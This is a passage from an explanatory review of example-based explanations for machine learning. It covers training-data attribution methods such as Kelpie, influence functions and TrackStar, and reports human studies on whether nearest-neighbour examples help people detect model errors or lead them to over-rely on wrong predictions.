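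When only the top example was removed, ExamplE led on both graphs after 10 epochs, by 0.11 points to 0.01 on FB15k-237 and by 1.1 to 0.1 on WN18RR. These tiny figures are the most favourable to the abstract's claim.

#### Keeping only the examples

In a reverse test, Janik and Costabello deleted every fact with the target's predicate and put back only the examples. A small fall in probability is the better result in this test, because it suggests that the examples contain most of the information needed for the prediction.

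After 10 epochs on FB15k-237, the target's probability was 64.0 points lower with the examples and 62.2 points lower with random facts. After 100 epochs the model had recovered almost completely, and the drop was about 0.2 points for both. On WN18RR the model did not recover, and the drop after 100 epochs was 44.5 points with the examples and 41.6 with random facts. The paper gives both figures at 14 stages of training, and the drop was slightly smaller with random facts at 13 of them.

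The top example alone did better in this comparison than the full set. Keeping only that example usually beat keeping one random fact, though again by a small margin (41.8 points against 42.7 on WN18RR after 100 epochs). The recovery on FB15k-237 also shows that the model depended little on any particular example, since one random fact with the right predicate was enough, presumably because facts with other predicates supported the same prediction.

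#### Why similar facts may matter so little

For the prediction that Jackie Gleason influenced the comedian Artie Lange, ExamplE gives four examples about who influenced George Carlin, Conan O'Brien and Bill Maher. None of them mentions Lange or Gleason. TransE learns Lange's vector mainly from facts about Lange, so deleting the four examples can affect it only indirectly, through the predicate's vector or those of other entities. The examples show where the model placed Lange, but facts about him probably determined that position.

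### Kelpie: searching for the facts that matter

Kelpie looks for those facts directly. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, define two kinds of explanation for a predicted object:

- A necessary explanation is the smallest set of training facts about the subject whose removal makes the model predict a different object.
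- A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of facts about the subject that makes the model predict the same object for other entities when those facts are added to them.

A necessary explanation for the prediction that Barack Obama's nationality is American might include both his presidency and his membership of the 109th Congress, because removing only one would leave the other to support the prediction, as with houses A and B. But adding the single fact "president of the USA" to Xi Jinping may be enough to make the model predict that he is American.

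Kelpie finds a necessary explanation as follows:

1. Keep the 20 facts about the subject whose other entity is the fewest links away from the predicted object.
2. Create a copy of the subject, called a mimic, with a new random vector. Train this vector on all the subject's facts while the rest of the model stays fixed.
3. Train a second mimic in the same way, but without the candidate facts.
4. Compare the predicted object's rank for the two mimics. The difference estimates the effect of removing the candidates.
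5. Try single facts first, then combinations of up to four, until the estimated fall in rank passes a threshold.

Training one vector is much faster than retraining the model, but it only approximates retraining, because removing a fact would normally change other vectors too. Rossi and colleagues therefore tested the final explanations by retraining. They took 100 correct predictions for each model and graph, removed the facts in their explanations, retrained the model and counted how many predictions were no longer ranked first. YAGO3-10 in the table is a larger graph, with about 1.08 million training facts.

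| Graph and model | Kelpie | Kelpie, one fact only | Data Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 54% | 38% | 46% |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 59% | 44% | 34% |
| WN18RR, TransE | 92% | 79% | 77% |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 98% | 70% | 75% |
| YAGO3-10, TransE | 74% | 64% | 67% |
| YAGO3-10, ComplEx | 96% | 87% | 81% |

Much of Kelpie's advantage over the rival methods comes from removing facts in combination. For the prediction that the town of Penarth is in Wales, the rival methods removed the fact that Penarth is in South Wales, and the model still made the prediction. Kelpie also removed the facts that Penarth is in Glamorgan and in the Vale of Glamorgan, and the model no longer made the prediction.

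Some of these predictions would have dropped out of first place anyway, since retraining alone can cause that, and the table doesn't include random removal for comparison. On FB15k-237 with ComplEx, the 59% is about twice what Lonardi and colleagues later found. Still, testing 100 predictions per setting gives much stronger evidence than ExamplE's single prediction.

To test sufficient explanations, Rossi and colleagues added the chosen facts to ten other entities per prediction and retrained the model. On WN18RR, ComplEx then made the desired prediction in 83% of the 1,000 cases, and every explanation was a single fact. On FB15k-237, it did so in 38% of cases, with an average of 2.5 facts per explanation. One rival method explained the prediction that the actor Utpal Dutt was Indian by the fact that he was married, but adding that fact to other people did not lead the model to predict that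 they were Indian. Kelpie's explanation combined his home in Kolkata, his Hindu faith and his Indian and Bengali ethnicity, and adding those facts did lead to that prediction.

Necessary explanations were longer, averaging 3.2 facts on WN18RR and 3.8 on FB15k-237 with ComplEx, because every alternative source of support must be removed. To check that these sets were no longer than they needed to be, the researchers removed only part of each. This reduced the effect on first-place predictions by 39% to 76%, depending on the model and graph.

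Kelpie's explanations are not similar cases, though. They tell the user which facts about Penarth supported the prediction, and nothing about other Welsh towns.

### Removing similar texts

Neighbours did much better in a test with text classifiers. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, trained BERT, an early language model, on two tasks: judging whether a film review was positive and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For 50 test inputs, they removed the 50 or 500 training cases that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. The table gives the average fall in the probability of the original prediction, in percentage points.

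| Ranking method | Reviews, 50 removed | Reviews, 500 removed | Inference, 50 removed | Inference, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Euclidean distance | 2.8 | 54.0 | 10.2 | 26.6 |
| Cosine similarity | 7.2 | 43.0 | 8.8 | 30.6 |
| Influence functions | 5.4 | 52.6 | 4.2 | 40.7 |
| Gradient dot product | 5.8 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 44.6 |
| Gradient cosine | 8.2 | 52.8 | 3.0 | 27.9 |

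Removing the 500 nearest reviews reduced the probability by about half, as much as removing 500 chosen using influence functions. Neighbours can therefore cause a prediction as a group. But removing the 50 nearest by Euclidean distance had no more effect than removing 50 at random, and an explanation usually shows fewer than ten neighbours.

The nearest-neighbour and gradient rankings were only modestly correlated, so removing quite different sets of cases can have similar effects. A large effect shows that a set matters, but other sets may matter too.

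The comparison also favoured similarity because, to save time, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used gradients from only the last linear layer in these tests. Computing influence functions over BERT's top five layers took about five minutes per input, or six days for all 1,821 test reviews. Finding neighbours for the same reviews took about 0.2 seconds.

Another test was whether each method could reveal a known flaw in the inference model, which often decided that one sentence followed from another just because they shared many words. For errors of this kind, the word overlap within the top-ranked training case was 0.56 with Euclidean distance, 0.43 with influence functions and 0.40 for random cases. It was 0.39 for neighbours from a separate sentence-embedding model, so the higher overlap came from the latent space of the model that made the errors.

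*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found a similar advantage for neighbours. In fine-tuned language models, similarity between hidden states identified training cases of the right class more accurately than influence functions did. That test measures resemblance between cases more than their effect on the model. In a second test, each method was used to select data for fine-tuning. Similarity produced better models than influence functions on two of three tasks and about equally good ones on the third. This is evidence that similar cases are useful for training, but it doesn't directly test whether they explain an existing model's predictions.

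A noisy latent space is probably not the main limit on such searches. *Datamodels* (2022) used distance in an image network's last hidden layer as one way to choose training images to remove. Averaging the distances over as many as 1,000 networks did not discernibly change how large an effect removing the images had.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that teach it

Suppose a language model completes "Carleton College is located in the following country" with "USA". A reader would expect the relevant training passage to state where the college is. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tested this expectation with 5,415 facts, searching all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters.

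They compared two ordinary search methods, BM25 and Gecko, with methods based on gradients. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Gecko is a separate embedding model, so its neighbours do not come from the language model's own latent space. TrackStar, their own method, corrects gradients with an approximate Hessian and then compares them by cosine similarity.

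One measure was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the first passage that states the fact. The other, a "tail-patch" test, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed after the trained model took one more training step on a retrieved passage, averaged over the top ten passages.

| Method | MRR for passages stating the fact | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% |
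| Gecko embeddings | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

The search methods BM25 and Gecko were about twice as good as TrackStar at finding the fact, but TrackStar's passages had at least 2.5 times the effect on the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even those known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's, so the gap was not due to the search methods returning the wrong passages.

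Many of TrackStar's passages supported a good guess. For the prediction that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a listing for a baroque orchestra from Amsterdam. For the prediction that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, it was a biography of a professor with the same first name. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages strengthen the model's priors about names and common answers. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast about comics for a question about Cadillac.

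The tail-patch test favours gradient methods because it measures the effect of a gradient step, which is nearly what their scores estimate. It also doesn't measure the effect of removing a passage from the training data. A model that already predicts a fact well may improve little after another training step on the passage, even if it would never have learned the fact without it. The passages TrackStar retrieved contained the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be narrower in today's larger models.

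#### Retraining without the fact

Sindlinger and colleagues used much smaller models to do the retraining that was impractical for Chang and colleagues. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that supported certain facts. They studied only the facts that the first model had learned and the second had not, which were 52 facts in a general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia.

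For the Wikipedia facts, 19% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both entities, such as Paris and France, and 66% contained only one. The ranking used K-FAC, an approximation of the Hessian. The single-entity sentences may be errors, or they may have taught the model that "Paris" is a likely answer. The retraining does not show which, because for all but the most common entities the researchers had also removed sentences that mentioned only one.

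The results for grammar were mixed. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the same construction. For "the boy hurt himself", the figure was only 30% with the best influence method, though many of the other sentences were more loosely related, as "the boy hurt his knee" would be. BM25 found matching sentences every time.

#### How far the rankings agree

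*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that a method called LoRIF has extended influence estimates to models with 70 billion parameters by storing compressed gradients. Similarity search still takes far less compute, so several researchers have asked whether it could replace influence estimates or at least narrow the search for influential examples.

Anders and colleagues ranked 100,000 training documents for 100 prompts, once with BM25 and once with a Hessian-based influence estimate. For the model OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. When the influence estimate used gradients alone, which takes less compute, the overlap with BM25 was 1%. So part of the disagreement may come from poor influence estimates, assuming the Hessian-based version is more accurate.

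BM25 scores documents by the words they share with a prompt. In a mix of the 100 most influential documents for each prompt and 100 random ones, it scored an influential document above a random one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using it as a first filter would therefore discard many influential documents before anyone estimated their influence.

The broadest recent comparison, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), tested 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods ranked training examples using gradients, the model's own hidden states, separate embedding models or shared words. Rankings from gradients and from embeddings had a negligible correlation in models of different sizes.

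They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same type. Even those accuracies may overstate the agreement, because the test fits each query separately and can make predictions by reversing a ranking. That could explain why plain gradients predicted the Hessian-based choices well even though the two rankings had almost no correlation.

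Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models without the selected documents, so their results show that the methods give different results but not which one is right. For a first filter that takes little compute, they recommend a method of the same type as the compute-intensive one, which rules out an embedding search as a substitute for gradients.

The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* retrieves training passages with the same encoder that it uses for prediction. The paper describes the result as "similarity not causation", so it doesn't need to show that the retrieved passages caused the prediction.

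## Do similar examples help people judge predictions?

An example can help people judge a prediction even if it had no influence on that prediction. Suppose a network labels a bird a Caspian tern, but the Caspian terns shown beside it have a different beak. The user then has a reason to reject the label. Only experiments with people can show whether users notice such differences.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

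Studies with human participants measure five main outcomes:

- preference, or which explanations people like or find helpful
- trust, or how far people say they would rely on the system
- speed, or how quickly they decide
- forward simulation, or how well they predict the model's output (in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants practised on 20 cases with feedback, then predicted the model's answer for 20 more without it)
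- error detection, or how well they tell the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones

Measuring people's preference and trust cannot show that an explanation is informative, because a display can raise both equally for right and wrong predictions. If three attractive photographs of the predicted class lead people to accept 95% of the correct predictions and 95% of the wrong ones, people may like the photographs and trust the system, but they haven't learned which predictions to believe. Speed alone is also insufficient, since the fastest strategy is to accept every prediction.

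Much of the early support for examples concerned which explanations users prefer. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) cites a 2020 study by Jeyakumar and colleagues as evidence that users heavily prefer explanation by example. Doctors may not share this preference. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) surveyed 32 clinicians. Twelve favoured LIME's highlighting of important phrases, while seven described similar past patients as clinically helpful, for example in planning treatment. These counts come from written comments, so they are not votes for one method over the other.

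Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians an explanation from SimplEx, which rebuilds an embedding from weighted examples. The examples were two patients, weighted 66% and 34%. Most of the clinicians said the explanation would affect their confidence in the prediction. Kenny and colleagues describe this as a pilot with no control group or significance tests. A change in confidence is useful only if confidence rises for correct predictions and falls for wrong ones, and the clinicians' answers don't show whether this would happen.

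### Neighbours against heat maps

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested error detection with 320 people without special training. Participants saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and had to say whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, and each of the other three groups also saw one kind of heat map. Two of the heat maps, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, depend on the classifier. The third marks the main object in the photograph without using the classifier.

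Half of the participants judged ImageNet photographs, which mostly show familiar things, and the other half judged photographs of dog breeds. In both sets, the network had labelled a third of the images correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third contained adversarial noise, faint changes designed to make the network fail.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Dog breed accuracy |
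|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Main object only | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the neighbours helped people judge predictions significantly better than GradCAM or the main-object map did. The average was 3.6 points higher with neighbours than with the confidence score alone, but the paper reports no significant advantage. Before each question, all five groups saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. The comparison therefore tests whether the nearest images add anything to random ones, and may understate the benefit of showing examples.

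Neighbours helped most clearly when the predicted class looked different from the input. For example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, but the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Neighbours also helped people confirm correct labels when part of the animal was hidden.

With dogs, showing people the neighbours reduced their accuracy by 4.5 points. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%, and no group's average reached that. The drop came mainly from the images with adversarial noise. The network often misclassified these dogs as a very similar breed, and the nearest images of that breed made the wrong label look right.

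For photographs without the noise, the researchers estimated accuracy on the full data set by weighting easy and hard images by how often they occur. People who saw neighbours scored 82.88% on dogs, the best result of any group. A rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 50% scored 81.14%. Showing neighbours therefore helped slightly with ordinary dog photographs but did harm with manipulated ones.

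A smaller test on ImageNet used 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.67% of the time, compared with 68.00% for the five who saw GradCAM. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that neighbours have an advantage even among people familiar with heat maps.

### Showing the AI's mistakes on similar cases

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 13 participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000, and another 13 guessed professions from short biographies. They first decided 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases again with the AI's prediction, half with LIME's feature weights and half with the two nearest training cases. Each training case was shown with both the AI's prediction and the true answer. The software found these neighbours from the input features, not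 in a latent space.

| Task | Alone | With feature weights | With two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI was right on 62.5% of these cases, so people with examples did better than either people or the AI alone. Copying the true label of the nearest example would have been right only about 60% of the time on the full test data, so participants must have reasoned further. Seeing the cases a second time doesn't explain the gain, because they saw the feature-weight cases twice too.

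Most of the benefit seems to have come from the AI's visible mistakes. The published counts can be combined across both tasks for the cases where the AI was wrong:

| AI's predictions on the two examples | Participants decided correctly |
|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 |
| One wrong | 5 of 22 |
| Both right | 9 of 33 |

In this sample, whenever the AI was wrong on both examples, it was also wrong about the new case. Seeing one mistake was no more helpful than seeing none. When the AI was right on both examples but wrong about the new case, people rejected its error only about a quarter of the time. So the examples were a good guide only when they happened to reveal a weakness in the AI.

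The study was small and exploratory. The improvement over working alone was statistically significant for professions (*p* = 0.04) but not quite for income (*p* = 0.07). Nearly three quarters of the participants had often used machine learning or considered themselves experts. The researchers also included a higher proportion of AI errors than would occur in practice, which gave people more opportunities to correct the AI.

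### Marking the part that matches

A nearest neighbour doesn't show which part of the image made the two similar. Kenny and colleagues draw a box around the part of the new image that counted most towards the prediction. Their software then compares it with the parts of the 50 nearest training images that also influenced the network, and boxes the one with the closest embedding. In one case, the network had labelled a pot pie decorated with lemons "lemon", and the boxes paired a lemon on the pie with the flesh of a lemon in a training photograph.

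The researchers showed 163 people 24 wrong predictions and 8 correct ones, each with a single training image. Every participant saw half of the wrong predictions with boxes and half without. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the label was correct.

The boxes made little difference to how people judged most errors. In an unplanned analysis, Kenny and colleagues looked separately at the ambiguous errors, such as the pie. In one of the two image sets, people rated these labels as more correct with boxes (3.04) than without (2.83). The evidence is weak, because the one-tailed *p*-value was 0.036 and a two-tailed test would give about 0.07.

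Kenny and colleagues conclude that highlighting improves people's sense of how correct an ambiguous label is, and that plain examples do not. But plain examples were the control condition, and no group went without examples, so the study can't show whether plain examples changed people's ratings.

It is also unclear whether the higher ratings were an improvement. The label "lemon" is partly correct for a photograph containing lemons, and the boxes may have helped people see why the network chose it. But if seeing why the network chose a wrong diagnosis led a doctor to rate it as more correct, the boxes would have done harm.

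### Typical examples instead of the nearest ones

People who don't know a subject can't easily tell whether an input belongs with its neighbours. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, studied this with handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Their method, FGNS, chooses examples that have the typical features of the predicted class:

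1. LIME finds the patches of each training image that mattered most to the network.
2. For each class, the software combines these patches across 1,000 images and keeps those that recur in about the same place.
3. It neutralises each patch in turn and measures how much the network's confidence changes across the class, then discards patches with little effect.
4. It sorts the remaining patches into seven clusters by shape, keeps the most important one in each cluster, and removes any that largely overlap.
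5. It builds a prototype of the class by taking the median value of each pixel over all the training images.
6. It shows the three training images of the predicted class that best match the prototype inside the chosen patches.

Step 6 gives each candidate image *N* a score, where lower is better:

*L*(*N*) = ρ Σ_i ‖*M*_i ⊙ (*N* − *P*)‖²

*P* is the prototype, *M*_i is 1 inside patch *i* and 0 outside it, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and ρ is a constant. Suppose images have four pixels, the prototype is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the only patch covers the first two pixels. The image (1, 0, 0, 1) scores 0 and the image (0, 0, 1, 0) scores 1. FGNS ranks the first image above the second, even though the first differs from the prototype in both pixels outside the patch.

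This formula doesn't include the new image. If the software ranks every training image in the class, as Ford and Keane describe, all inputs with the same predicted label get the same three examples. They also describe first using a twin system to retrieve candidates for the new image, in which case the examples could vary. Either way, FGNS is closer to choosing class prototypes than to searching for neighbours.

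#### The test with Kannada digits

Ford and Keane recruited 98 English speakers online. One group saw FGNS examples, and the other saw the usual neighbours from a twin system. Participants judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong.

| Measure | FGNS | Twin system |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong predictions (1 to 5) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Rated correctness of correct predictions (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.35 |
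| Right judgements | 70% | 65% |
| Wrong judgements | 17% | 21% |
| Seconds per item | 12.93 | 15.68 |

The FGNS group was better at detecting errors and no more doubtful of correct predictions. It was also faster, which counts in the method's favour because accuracy rose too. Errors were probably easier to detect because typical images make the mismatch clearer, while a search for the nearest images in the predicted class finds unusual ones that resemble the misread digit. The FGNS examples were farther from the new digit than the twin system's (6.87 against 4.92) but closer to the class prototype (4.14 against 5.55).

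Trust, satisfaction and rated helpfulness did not differ significantly between the groups, even though one group made better judgements. Both groups rated the explanations more helpful for correct predictions (about 4.4) than for wrong ones (about 3.2). Asking people which explanations they find helpful would therefore not have revealed the improvement, and would have favoured explanations that agree with the prediction.

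FGNS examples are weaker evidence of how the network represents a particular digit, because the final ranking compares their pixels with those of the class prototype. The study also had no group without examples and none that saw only the prototype, so a single clear picture of each digit might have worked as well. The prototype is a pixel-by-pixel median, which suits Kannada digits because they are clean and centred but would probably produce a blur from ordinary photographs.

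### Adjusting an example to fit the case

When a model predicts a number, the user also needs to know how the differences between an example and the new case should change that number. Property valuers already work this way, starting from the sale price of a similar house, called a comparable, and adding or subtracting money for each difference. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to work out these adjustments.

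Using a single rate per feature can produce large errors. Suppose a model adds $100,000 for each extra room up to three, and $20,000 for each room after that. Adjusting a two-room house to five rooms at its local rate would add $300,000, but the model would add only $140,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore trace a path from the comparable house to the new one in several short steps. They use gradient descent to fit a separate linear formula for each step to the model's predictions along the path.

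To make paths easier for people to follow, the training objective also penalises steps that change many features, features that change more than once, reversals of direction and steps of very unequal size. Stronger penalties make the path simpler but less faithful to the model.

The paper's example begins with a house that sold for $600,000:

| Change to match the new house | Adjustment | Adjusted price |
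|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to the city centre from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

A second comparable, which sold for $710,000, comes to $662,300 after adjustment. Weighting the two adjusted prices by each house's similarity to the new house (46% and 54%) gives an estimate of $620,200. Without the adjustments, the estimate would be about $659,400. The figures include small rounding differences.

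The steps let a reader question the model without knowing anything about AI. For example, an extra $44,800 for being 0.05 miles closer to the centre looks far too high. But the steps follow the model only roughly. The model predicted $554,400 for the first comparable and $504,600 for the new house, a fall of $49,800, while the steps add up to a fall of $29,300.

#### Better estimates, but from what?

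Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 330 people online, who estimated house prices or salaries. Each person saw comparables alone or with one of three additions: a linear regression, linear adjustments, or traced adjustments. For each case, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value.

People who saw traced adjustments made smaller errors than the other groups (*p* < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (*p* = 0.0008), though the paper shows the averages only in charts. The other three displays, which included unadjusted examples and examples with linear adjustments, did not differ significantly from one another. People were more accurate with two comparables than with one, but less accurate with four than with three.

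These results don't show that participants understood the model better. In a separate test on house prices, the traced estimates were more accurate than those of the other methods, so people could have improved by copying the displayed estimate. A group that saw only the final estimate would have shown how much the examples and steps helped. Participants also had to estimate the true value, not predict the AI's output or say whether the AI was wrong.

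The narrower ranges need similar caution, since a person can be confident and mistaken. Zhang and colleagues combined accuracy and confidence into one score, which was best for traced adjustments. Their main measures did not include the share of ranges that contained the true value, which would show directly whether people's 90% confidence was justified.

In interviews with 25 students who used the display, some said they liked following one change at a time, while others found the table overwhelming. One student became convinced by the adjusted prices after a few practice cases and then felt too lazy to open the detailed steps, so could no longer use them to spot a mistake.

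Five property professionals also tried the method and found that changing one feature at a time was close to their normal practice. One objected that the houses between the comparable and the new property are imaginary and have no market price, so each further adjustment could add uncertainty.

### When examples persuade people to accept errors

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that examples often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, including incorrect ones (over-reliance). The income and profession study found no such increase, but its examples were not limited to the predicted class and were shown alongside the AI's mistakes.

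Similar examples seem most likely to mislead people when the classes look alike, the user doesn't know them well, and every example comes from the predicted class. The search then selects the images that make an error hardest to see. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw such examples accepted 81.5% of a classifier's wrong bird labels. Results were better on ImageNet in the 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, probably because most people know roughly what everyday objects look like.

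In the bird experiment described earlier, people who saw one image from each of the five most probable species accepted fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer correct ones. They might have become better at spotting errors, or just less willing to accept any prediction.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, can separate these effects. Its measure of discrimination is

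*d*′ = *z*(share of correct predictions accepted) − *z*(share of wrong predictions accepted)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who accepts right and wrong predictions equally often has a *d*′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are. The average rates in the bird experiment give a *d*′ of about 0.58 with one species and 0.82 with five. Images from rival species therefore seem to have improved people's judgement as well as making them more cautious, though this calculation ignores differences between individuals.

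One image per species is still weak evidence. When Nguyen and colleagues reordered the classifier's most probable species by the cosine similarity between the new photograph and the nearest image of each, accuracy fell from 85.83% to 60.20%. A vote among the 20 nearest training images reached 85.46%. Showing a similarity score beside each of the five images could therefore mislead people about which species is most likely.

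The experiment also doesn't show exactly what helped. The five-species display added four rival species but removed four of the five images from the predicted one. It also revealed the classifier's other likely answers, which a list of names could have done without pictures. No group saw only the label, so images from the predicted species may have been worse than no examples at all.
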